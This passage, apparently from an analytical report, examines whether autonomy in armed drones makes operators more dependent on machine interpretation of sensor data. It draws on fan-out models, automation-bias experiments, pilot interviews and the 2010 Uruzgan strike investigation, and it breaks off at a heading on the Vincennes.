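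Queisner concludes that machines increasingly organise and determine what crews perceive and do. Franz and Queisner add that armed forces now tend to describe the operator as a more and more passive supervisor of autonomous machines (*The Actors Are Leaving the Control Station*, 2018, in *Image Action Space*, edited by Feiersinger, Friedrich and Queisner).

A bolder claim is that military AI is gradually taking over the search of sensor data too. A person normally searches the video from a Reaper drone, but with Project Maven, software searches it and a person looks at what the software has marked. General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven, wanted to spare people from staring at a screen for 11 hours at a time. Under the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services, software would take data straight from the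 sensors, combine them and help interpret them. If this works as intended, software will often process the data behind a commander's knowledge of the battlefield before any person sees them.

Queisner's evidence supports a weaker claim. His crews depend on the screen because they sit thousands of kilometres from the scene, and they would depend on it just as much if they flew every metre by hand. They also interpret most of the video themselves. Their dependence on visualisation therefore comes from distance and has little to do with autonomy. The stronger claim does concern autonomy, but much of the evidence for it is what officials and companies say their software will do. Such statements show what they want to automate but don't establish how far operators have stopped checking.

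### Three things an operator may need the machine for

An operator may depend on a machine to know what is there, what deserves attention, and what the machine itself is about to do.

The label "military lorry" describes what is there. If the video is on the screen and sharp enough, the operator can compare the label with the picture and may notice if the label is wrong.

The choice of what to watch is harder to check. Someone or something has to pick which of six video feeds to watch, or which two minutes out of eight hours. The defence company Anduril markets its Lattice software as showing operators "decision points" instead of "noise". This is useful, since most footage of an empty road is noise. But if the software wrongly counts a lorry as noise, the operator has no reason to look, however good the video is.

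Knowing what the drone will do next matters most to a supervisor on the loop, who can stop an attack only if they know in time that it is coming. Dependence on the machine for this knowledge grows with autonomy almost by definition, because the operator of a drone that waits for every command has nothing to predict.

A drone's explanations can help its supervisor predict what it will do. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) proposes that a drone should report, on request, what information it had, what it decided and why. An armed drone built this way might report that it is following a lorry because it has classified the lorry as military with 87 per cent confidence. The supervisor would then know where the drone is going, but would have no independent evidence about the lorry.

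### More drones per operator

The most obvious way for autonomy to increase dependence is by letting one person run more drones. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that a person can handle at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the operator must spend on the robot at each visit. For drones, the formula is:

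drones per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A drone might search alone for 120 seconds and then need 30 seconds of attention. While it searches, the operator has time to deal with four other drones before returning to it, so the formula gives 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. The added 1 is the drone the operator is dealing with, so the formula assumes that this drone keeps working usefully during that time. If it has to circle and wait for instructions, the operator gets the work of only four drones.

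For one operator to run 20 drones, each drone's neglect time must be 19 times as long as its interaction time. Either each drone must work alone for 570 seconds, or the operator must finish with each one in about 6 seconds.

Both solutions leave each drone with a twentieth of the operator's time, but they affect dependence differently. With 570 seconds of neglect, the operator still has half a minute to study each picture. In the nine and a half minutes between visits, though, a drone flying at 60 km/h covers 9.5 km of road, and the operator relies on software to report anything important along the way. With 6-second visits, the operator returns about every two minutes and misses less, but has hardly any time to study each picture.

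Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts. The operator reviews the robots and chooses one, recalls what it was doing and what problems it faced, works out what it should do, and gives the command. They found that giving the command takes up little of the time when one person controls many robots, so most of those 6 seconds would have to be saved in the other parts, where the operator finds out about the situation and thinks about it. Software can shorten these by ranking the drones, summarising each scene in a few symbols and recommending a target, but the machine then makes judgements that the operator used to make.

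That last step is an inference from the work of Olsen and Wood. They ran simulated search robots and welcomed the prospect of smarter robots taking over some of the user's problem-solving.

Fan-out also doesn't measure whether a robot is doing the right thing. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warn that a robot can appear effective as it quickly approaches its goal, even if it is heading into a dead end. A drone that has followed the wrong lorry for nine minutes without losing sight of it would also appear effective.

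Researchers dispute how well the formula predicts the size of real teams. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time in advance, by leaving simulated robots alone until they reached a goal or stopped making progress, and the resulting figures were too high. Videotapes showed that users often saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or did not trust a robot with small problems and gave it shorter tasks. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. Under the simple formula, an operator who returns to each drone after 60 seconds, when it could have worked alone for 120, can run three drones instead of five.

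*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* gives the opposite result, that the largest team an operator can manage is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. That maximum depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the operator attends to the robots. But this result comes from mathematics and simulation, which may leave out the distrust that Olsen and Wood saw on their tapes.

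Distrusting a drone makes an operator less efficient, but trusting it too much is dangerous. If a drone can work unattended for only 120 seconds before its performance drops, an operator who leaves it for 300 seconds lets it run for three minutes in that worse state. A drone that needs approval to attack would waste those minutes, but one that attacks unless someone stops it may choose targets badly while nobody is watching.

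### Less time per decision

More drones also produce more alerts. If the 244 alerts in the earlier example arrived within an hour, one operator who did nothing else would have just under 15 seconds for each. At Maven's 1,000 recommendations an hour, one person would have 3.6 seconds per recommendation, and a team of 20 dividing the work evenly would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

In fifteen seconds, an operator may be able to compare a label with the object inside the box, but can rarely search the rest of the image, since people can overlook even large, clear targets for minutes. Under time pressure, the operator therefore depends on software to point out what deserves attention well before it becomes impossible to check what is there. With even less time, the operator can only read the label.

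Transmission delay also reduces the time an operator has to decide. If pictures take two seconds to reach a distant operator and commands take two seconds to return, a four-second veto window leaves no time to think, because even an instant veto would arrive just as the window closed.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in its 2021 final report that even the best operator could not defend against many machines manoeuvring thousands of times a second. That is a good argument for automating a ship's defence against missiles. But a drone watching a lorry on an open road can usually circle for another minute, so if its operator has only four seconds to decide, someone probably chose that limit. Autonomy can even give the operator more time, because a drone that keeps the lorry in view by itself frees the operator to study it.

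### Weak and jammed links

A drone that has lost its radio link is in much the same position as one whose operator is busy elsewhere. Olsen and Goodrich therefore compare communication delay to neglect, and observe that engineers designing for slow links have already had to build robots that can work alone for longer.

A weak link also changes what the operator sees. Suppose jamming has reduced a link to 10 kilobits a second. Compressed video at 2 megabits a second would need 200 times that capacity, but a 100-byte message with a label, confidence score, position and time would take less than a tenth of a second to send. These figures suggest that designers have a strong reason to let the drone interpret its own images and send only the results. The operator could still receive some pictures. A compressed still image of 50 kilobytes would take 40 seconds to arrive, and a 3-kilobyte image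 cropped to the detected object would take 2.4 seconds.

Such a small picture lets the operator check whether the object is a lorry, but not whether the software left out something that deserved attention, such as people standing next to the lorry or a second lorry elsewhere.

### Symbols in place of images

Operators may get symbols on a map even when the link could carry video, because twenty moving videos are hard to follow. A map shows much better where the drones are in relation to each other and to friendly troops, which helps the operator keep them from colliding. Using the same map to decide what to attack is a problem, because a red square looks the same whether the image behind it was clear or doubtful.

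Some symbols have no underlying image that an operator could check. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme revealed in 2015 by documents Edward Snowden had leaked, used machine learning on mobile phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers, and displayed people's movements as coloured lines and dots on a map. It picked out Ahmad Zaidan as one of the most suspicious people. He was a journalist who had long headed Al Jazeera's Islamabad office and had interviewed senior al-Qaeda figures, including Osama bin Laden. A reporter covering al-Qaeda might well travel and make calls much as a courier does. Studying the map more closely would not have revealed the difference, but someone who knew of his broadcasts could have explained the pattern at once.

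### Why dependence need not grow

All four causes involve choices about how to use autonomy, and engineers can automate flight without automating interpretation, which is harder. The engineering professor Mary Cummings argued at a workshop (National Academies, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?*, 2018) that, given good sensors, basic skills are fairly easy to automate, while tasks that need expertise under uncertainty are the hardest. By that reasoning, keeping a drone on course is much easier to automate than judging whether a man with a tool is a fighter.

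Automating flight alone can reduce dependence on machine interpretation. The drone in the fan-out example needs attention for 30 seconds out of every 150. An operator who has only that drone, and spends those 30 seconds steering it, can watch the video for the other 120. Olsen and Goodrich also found, in an experiment with very few participants, that people driving a robot with a more autonomous control scheme could solve many more arithmetic problems at the same time.

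Whether dependence grows then depends on how the operator's freed time is used. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, already described a trend towards using it to manage several robots. This makes economic sense and is probably the main reason to expect dependence to grow in practice, even though the technology doesn't require it. An armed force that automated flight and then gave each operator five drones would have used all the time saved to operate more drones.

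Operators can also refuse automation they have. The Reaper's makers designed it to fly itself for most of a mission. Timothy Cullen found in his thesis on Reaper crews that pilots changed the control station and their own procedures to share control with the autopilot, and avoided modes they knew could fail. Franz and Queisner note that the crews did this mainly to manoeuvre faster and hit a target at a set time, not to identify targets better. They also doubt that crews could do the same in newer stations, where computers analyse far more data before anyone sees it.

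The operator may also still have the original video or another source of information. Agrawal and colleagues describe DroneResponse, a system for emergency services in which several drones search a river for a drowning person. People supervise on the loop, and the drones plan much of their own work. When the software's confidence passes a threshold, the drone sends an alert, and a human commander looks at the imagery to check whether it shows the victim. If branches hide part of the object, the commander can ask for views from other heights and angles. People on the scene can tell the drones where the current tends to trap swimmers, and supervisors can reduce a drone's autonomy in weather that its software was not trained for.

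DroneResponse thus combines considerable autonomy with a human check on what the drones detect. It does less to reduce the human's reliance on the software for where to look, since the software raises no alert for a swimmer it scores below the threshold. Unlike most operators of armed drones, the commander also has friendly people in a boat who will soon reach the spot and see for themselves.

The original image is valuable partly because people and software make different mistakes. Cummings showed how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a computer read it as a speed-limit sign. A person looking at the same image would see a stop sign with tape on it. A second person is less useful if both look at the same poor video. A Reaper patrol may involve up to 200 people, according to Franz and Queisner, and many of them see the target through a single feed. Soldiers who could see the road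 from the ground would add more than another ten analysts watching that feed.

A more basic objection is that crews depended on machines long before AI. A pilot in cloud trusts an altimeter, and a radar operator never sees the aircraft that the dot represents. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Franz and Queisner, observes that in most missions by crewed aircraft the target is just a set of coordinates from another source, and the pilot rarely stays to see the result. A Reaper crew that watches a house for hours can check much more than that pilot could, so removing the pilot from the aircraft sometimes reduced dependence on other people's interpretations.

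Soldiers relied on instruments long before machines began labelling objects for them. But an altimeter measures one quantity, and engineers can state its likely error before take-off, whereas the reliability of a label such as "military lorry" changes with the surroundings. Long experience with instruments is therefore weak evidence that operators will know when to trust a label.

### When there is no link

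If the drone has no link at all, the operator has no display to depend on. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, can work without a link, as can a drone that searches for targets by itself. The operator still depends on machine interpretation, because the drone attacks according to how its software interprets the sensor data, and nobody can correct it.

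The operator's reliance has shifted to work done before launch. This too is an inference, though a fairly direct one, since the operator can neither learn nor change anything after launch. The operator depends on the engineers who chose the drone's training images, the testers who measured its errors, and whoever set the threshold. The operator also depends on earlier reconnaissance to know what is in the area, and on settings that determine where the drone may search, for how long, and what it does if it finds nothing.

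A useful comparison is Olsen and Wood's example of a factory robot, which takes a day to set up and then runs for months without attention, so one person can be responsible for many. Olsen and Goodrich count reprogramming as interaction, and add that a robot may work alone for long periods only because its designers spend far more time reprogramming it. However, a factory changes little after the robot is set up.

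Where a drone is launched can matter more than how good its software is. In the earlier example, the same software was right in about 2 of 100 alerts over the quiet district and 98 of 100 over the army. A drone without a link that attacked the first object to pass the threshold would almost certainly hit the wrong thing in the district and very probably hit a military vehicle over the army. A person who knows the area can account for this before launch, but only with a reasonable estimate of how many military vehicles are there and how the software performs in such surroundings.

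Some settings must also cover events that an operator would otherwise handle. A DroneResponse drone normally flies home when its battery runs low. The designers planned an exception for when a sailor is overboard and no other help is nearby: a drone that can float would stay and land on the water as a beacon. A supervisor could reverse this during the mission. Without a link, the drone would follow whatever rule it took off with, even if that rule no longer suited the situation.

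### The conditions for the claim

Dependence on machine interpretation grows with autonomy when armed forces use the time autonomy frees to operate more drones or attack faster, or when operators receive software's conclusions instead of data they could have checked. It need not grow when operators keep the original images, have time to study them and can consult an independent source. The table's entries are inferred from these causes, not measured.

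| Arrangement | Depends on the machine for what is there? | For what deserves attention? | For what the drone will do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone flies itself; the operator watches the full video | No more than before | No more than before | Somewhat more, for the route |
| One operator supervises 20 drones and gets an image with each alert | More, if time is short | Much more | More |
| The operator gets only labels or map symbols | Almost completely | Almost completely | More, if the drone acts without waiting for approval |
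| The drone has no link | Completely, after launch | Completely, after launch | Completely, apart from limits set before launch |

A supervisor needs to predict what a drone will do only when the drone acts by itself, so that form of dependence is hard to remove through design. The other two forms vary widely even at the same level of autonomy.

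## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes in experiments?

People often miss a machine's mistakes that they could have noticed on their own, and they sometimes reject a machine that is right. In experiments, the balance between these errors depends on what the machine does for them, how reliable it has been, and probably their training. Very few of the experiments had people use an armed drone's display. Most of the evidence comes from navigation tasks, control rooms and surveys.

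*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, errors of omission and errors of commission. An operator makes an error of omission by overlooking a tank because the software drew no box around it, and an error of commission by approving an attack on a bus because its label reads "military lorry". The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine's is better.

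### Awareness lost to automation

In the classic 1995 experiment, described in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, did part of the work and then failed. People took longer to decide after the failure when their situation awareness was low. "Out of the loop" here means that a person has lost track of a process, not that nobody can stop a weapon.

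People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working through the information and begun to receive it passively. Someone who watches software search a road for ten minutes may remember only the boxes it drew on the screen, without the rough idea of where the lorries and people were that they would have gained by searching the road themselves.

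Four years later, for *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures during the simulations. This time, situation awareness tended to rise with automation, and so did workload.

Small experiments can easily produce conflicting results like these, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They found that more automation went with better results while the machine worked and worse results when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the name for this pattern, the lumberjack effect, comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

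The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each study from least to most automated, and measured how well this ranking matched the ranking of their results. A score of +1 means the result always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
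| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures describe how consistently results changed with automation, not by how much. A small drop in performance counts as much as a disastrous one if both are statistically significant. The figure for awareness also combines conflicting results. Five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

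The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. A drone system that labels a lorry is doing the first, and one that proposes attacking it is doing the second. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, close to the minimum of −1. However, only two of the six studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, which is weak evidence for a rule about where automation should stop.

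The breakdowns in these studies were complete, and people had to take over a task that the machine had stopped doing. It would therefore be hasty to conclude from the result that machine interpretation is fairly harmless as long as people still choose the action. A drone operator whose recognition software crashes is in the same position as the people in the studies, and will probably notice that the boxes have disappeared from the screen. An operator who sees a wrong label gets no such warning, and may make a careful decision based on false information.

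### Nuclear crews who kept their awareness

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. They tested licensed nuclear power plant crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator, with different amounts of computer support. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose, but their workload did not fall as the lumberjack model predicts. More automation also did not harm their performance when something failed.

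Wickens and colleagues replied that Jamieson and Skraaning had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a program that guided crews through procedures, kept working throughout. This was like testing whether good software helps a drone crew deal with an engine fault, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what the crew does when the software itself is wrong.

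Their other criticisms concern measurement. The awareness test asked operators which readings mattered in a given situation, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The crews also rated themselves as feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

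Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion, which researchers have debated since. The criticism about the valve seems decisive here, because an experiment in which the software never erred cannot show how well professionals notice its errors. But Wickens and colleagues concede Jamieson and Skraaning's point that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard it as an open question whether its findings carry over.

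### When an aid is worse than none

People can do worse with an unreliable aid than they would alone. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, puts the threshold at a reliability of about 0.75. Below that level, people may keep relying on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. With a very reliable aid, people do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they followed the aid every time.

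In signal detection theory, which measures how well a person or machine tells targets from other objects, that threshold corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.35. An aid with this sensitivity could flag 75 per cent of targets and 25 per cent of other objects. If half of all objects are targets, three in four of its alerts are right. In the earlier example, where 50 of 10,000 objects are military vehicles, it would raise about 2,525 alerts, of which about 38 would be right. A threshold from a laboratory task is therefore of little use for judging a drone's aid until somebody has worked out how rare the targets are.

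People also make too little use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with or without an aid that gave its own judgement and estimated certainty. The aid had a sensitivity of 3, which is enough to flag 93 per cent of targets and only 7 per cent of everything else. Teams of a person and this aid still performed poorly and combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

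This suggests that people don't simply defer to machines. Someone may reject good advice on one picture and accept bad advice on the next because they have no way to tell which is which.

### What gets past the reviewer

Suppose software labels 100 objects and gets 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 2 through. If the label steers the reviewer's judgement, so that they catch only 30 per cent, they let 7 through. As a formula:

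errors that remain = machine's error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

If the same reviewer would have caught 80 per cent of the errors by judging the pictures before seeing the labels, the 5 extra errors they missed are the effect of automation bias. But bias doesn't explain the result if the pictures were so poor that nobody could have caught more than 30 per cent. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group without the machine's advice, or at least a record of people's judgements before they saw it.

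Reviewers can also add errors. If 10 of the software's 100 labels are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong labels but rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones removes 8 errors and creates 9, leaving 11 instead of 10. Whether it is worse to accept a wrong label or reject a correct one depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, as does the choice between approval and veto.

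Better software may not reduce errors as much as its makers expect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve the software's error rate from 10 per cent to 5, and reviewers, now seldom finding anything wrong, catch 50 per cent of its mistakes instead of 80. Undetected errors would rise from 2 per cent of the software's outputs to 2.5 per cent. To keep them at 2 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes.

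The catch rate can also matter more than whether the operator is in or on the loop. Suppose each of the 100 labels leads to a proposed attack and the operator fails to answer 20 of them in time, including 2 of the 10 wrong ones. An operator in the loop who catches 30 per cent of the other 8 errors approves 5.6 wrong attacks on average. A supervisor on the loop who catches 80 per cent lets through 1.6 of those 8, and the 2 unanswered ones also go ahead because nobody vetoed them, for an average of 3.6.

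The rates of 80 and 30 per cent are illustrations. The true rate for an armed drone's crew would depend on the picture, the time available and the kind of mistake, so no single experiment could establish it.

### Cadets and civilians identify targets

Two linked experiments come closer to checking a military label. The earlier one, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents.

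Respondents first identified a target themselves, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Switching from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one shows automation bias. Someone who sticks with a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct advice may be showing algorithm aversion. If people follow a mistaken human analyst just as readily as a mistaken algorithm, they are deferring to advice in general rather than to machines.

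Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust its advice. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to a new system could make them more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would, though a survey of civilians cannot establish that.

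In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education. They had thought the result could go either way. Officers might over-rely on AI because they need to decide quickly and seldom know how it works. But West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and cadets have a strong incentive to learn its limits, since they may have to use it in combat.

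The cadets were less prone to these distortions than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is the best recent evidence that people can avoid over-relying on automated targeting advice. It also gives some reason to doubt that results from ordinary students apply to soldiers.

But the comparison does not isolate military training. The public experiment, whose results came out in 2023, took place at least about two years before the cadets' experiment, and chatbots became familiar to many people in between. The cadets also came from one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove training was the cause.

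The cadets may not have been typical even of West Point. Kahn and colleagues recruited them through a compulsory course, which should have given a fair cross-section, but only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets they contacted completed the survey, for a small bonus in course points. The median participant took 12 minutes, so the survey provides little evidence of how people perform many hours into a drone patrol.

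### When two machines disagree

A Chalmers University experiment tested what people do when a drone's picture contradicts another machine. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 participants video simulations of an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies, with an unarmed drone scouting ahead. Participants had to decide whether to take manual control of the vehicle, not whether to attack.

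The researchers varied whether the vehicle asked the operator to take over when it met a problem or carried on without any input. They also varied whether the drone's information agreed or conflicted with the vehicle's sensor data.

Conflicting information made participants more likely to intervene, but did not make them significantly slower to decide. The second view therefore reduced their reliance on the first machine, which supports the earlier argument that an independent source is valuable. Participants may not have slowed down because they resolved the conflict quickly, or because they treated any disagreement as a reason to take over without looking further into it.

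A drone flying ahead of the vehicle may film an obstacle that has moved by the time the vehicle arrives. Andersson and Othman measured how often and how quickly people intervened, how confident they felt and where they looked. Those measures cannot show whether an operator caught a real mistake or took over because of an outdated picture.

The two machines conflicted in half the scenarios, so participants could hardly miss that disagreement was part of the test. An operator who sees one conflict in a week may take it for a glitch. Despite the conflicts, participants said they valued the drone's view because it gave them an overview and a sense of safety. Their estimates of how much they had relied on it also closely matched the eye-tracking data, so they knew fairly well which source they were using, which is modestly encouraging.

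Participants felt more responsible when the vehicle could ask them to take over than when it ran by itself, and they did not find the work more demanding. This could be a reason to keep a human in the loop, since a person who expects to decide may pay more attention, but the experiment does not show that participants noticed more errors.

Participants who drove often or had a strong sense of direction took longer over conflicts and had more confidence in their own judgement, and gamers reported lower workload. The study had only 33 participants, so these differences would need to be tested in a larger one before anyone used them to choose drone operators.

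### What working drone pilots report

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues at the University of Southampton interviewed nine professional pilots of medium and large drones. Five were serving in the Royal Air Force, and the nine averaged 527 hours on such aircraft. Each pilot described one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight and one when the system had prompted them to intervene.

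In three of the nine cases where the pilot acted first, the pilot was responding to a fault the system had not yet reported. Three more involved bad weather, one involved other aircraft, and in two the pilot was correcting a user's mistake. Experienced crews can therefore notice trouble before the automation does, at least in flight. They may not be able to do the same for a false label on a distant lorry, because a pilot can compare airspeed, altitude and engine readings, while the label may be based on a single image.

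Most of the cases in which the system called for help began with a faulty measurement. Four pilots described failures of the sensors that measure the air around the aircraft, one described a faulty battery sensor, and one described a failure of the units that measure the aircraft's motion. Pilots often spoke of trying to work out the cause while already choosing what to do. Across all the interviews, they referred to display indications more than to anything else, which fits their reliance on the display as the main way of knowing what the aircraft is doing.

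These interviews cannot show what share of a machine's mistakes people catch. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues asked pilots about events that had not ended in a crash, and pilots can describe only problems that somebody eventually noticed. An operator who approved a wrong label and never learned of it could not report the mistake.

The group's later survey, *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026), compared drone operators who had at least 100 hours of experience in crewed aircraft with those who had less, 38 people in all. Both groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general, but those with more crewed experience rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy. They may have learned from flying in a cockpit how much a remote display leaves out. The survey asked only for opinions and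 did not test whether these pilots catch more errors.

Fighter pilots, too, seem able to distrust one drone without distrusting the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which experienced pilots monitored four drones designed to accompany crewed aircraft, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone for a strike. One unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others, although earlier research had suggested that it would. This is good news for supervisors of several drones, provided that the drones fail independently. If all four run the same recognition software, the three that look reliable may share a fault that has not yet appeared.

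Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, found that the frequency and intensity of failures can have different effects on drone operators, and that trust influenced how heavy the work felt when automation failed. They suggest that designers consider raising operators' trust to soften the effect of failures. This is sensible for obvious failures, because an operator who panics and switches everything off has more to do, but more trust is likely to make a plausible false label harder to catch.

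*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied certified pilots on real drone flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in New York State. Greater autonomy made little difference to how well the pilots followed the aircraft's track or understood the situation. This is weak support at most for Jamieson and Skraaning, because the pilots were much alike and few of the flights used high autonomy. The sample was also so small that a real loss of awareness could easily have gone unnoticed.

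### How far students and simulators stand in for crews

Of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 used students as participants, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Experience did not appear to change the pattern, but with so few expert studies, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. The results from the cadets and the fighter pilots give more reason to think that training matters. In both cases, it seems to have made people more selective about when they trusted the machine.

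A simulation also leaves out conditions that could make people catch more mistakes or fewer. Students have no rules of engagement to follow and are not held accountable for a wrong answer, so they may check less carefully than a crew would. But they are rested, no commander is pressing them for a decision, and they can ask for another picture without keeping a patrol waiting. A military crew has several people who might spot a mistake, though they may all be looking at the same feed, and a junior member may hesitate to contradict a label that a senior one has accepted.

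Experiments probably differ from real operations most seriously in how often the machine makes errors. If software made one mistake in 1,000 labels and each participant saw 50 labels, about 95 per cent of participants would never see a mistake, and the experimenters would learn almost nothing. They therefore have to make errors much more common. Participants soon discover that the machine is fallible and may watch it more closely than they would a system that had been right all month, so this difference is likely to make experiments overstate how well people catch mistakes.

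## What happened when operators acted on processed sensor data in war?

Operators have approved attacks on civilians and friendly aircraft after misreading accurate data or accepting a wrong reading from software. Official investigations describe three such failures in detail. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, people watching drone video mistook a civilian convoy for insurgents. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes reported that an airliner was descending while the ship's own system showed it climbing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries classified two friendly aircraft as missiles, and the people in charge allowed the attacks.

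Only the attack on the convoy involved a drone. The Vincennes was a crewed warship, and Patriot batteries fire missiles from the ground. But their crews did much the same job as the supervisor of a highly automated drone. They watched computer-generated symbols and numbers and had a few minutes at most to decide whether the object these represented was hostile. These cases are the best-documented precedents for supervising automated identification. The US think tank CNAS (2017) points out that the US military can draw on decades of experience with highly automated weapons.

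Investigators study attacks that went wrong and seldom examine those that a crew rightly called off, so these cases can show how supervision fails but not how often.

### Uruzgan: people misread the video

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents in Uruzgan province. A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. The American commander on the ground came to believe that the vehicles held insurgents moving around his flank to reinforce others nearby.

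He waited several hours before ordering an attack. An AC-130 gunship was also in the area for part of that time. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction that cites the official investigation, quotes the AC-130 commander's warning at 05:31 that he had enough fuel to stay only five more minutes unless he had a target to fire on. US helicopters then attacked the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12.

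The Predator's display showed video, and people decided what was in it. The official findings do not mention any software that labelled the vehicles or their passengers. The ground commander based his order on the crew's verbal report of what they saw on screen, and that report may have lost as much information as the camera did.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found fault at several points along this chain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists his main conclusions. The drone crew reported inaccurately, and drone personnel ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan failed to analyse the situation and did not give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles,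 where they were or which way they were heading.

The coarse picture and narrow field of view cannot fully explain the mistake, because the crew played down contrary information they already had. A sharper camera would only have given them better evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident* quotes the investigation's description of the crew's work as "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting".

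Even after the attack, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although Predator video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) offers a different explanation, based on transcripts of what the American personnel said to each other during the operation. Holder argues that they worked together throughout to make sure a strike they had already decided was desirable would count as legal. On this account, they took the rules seriously but used them more to justify an attack than to test whether it was right. Adding more people to such a conversation could strengthen the justification for a strike without anyone checking again who was in the vehicles.

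A human was in the loop throughout, and several people could have prevented the attack. The ground commander could have withheld his order, the drone crew could have reported their doubts, and the command posts could have challenged the crew's reading. The helicopter crews could presumably have questioned the target too.

General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McChrystal also asked the US Air Force to investigate the drone crew, and approved new training that included standard terminology for use under stress. Standard terms make sense when a commander knows a scene mainly through someone else's description.

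### The Vincennes: the data were right and the crew was wrong

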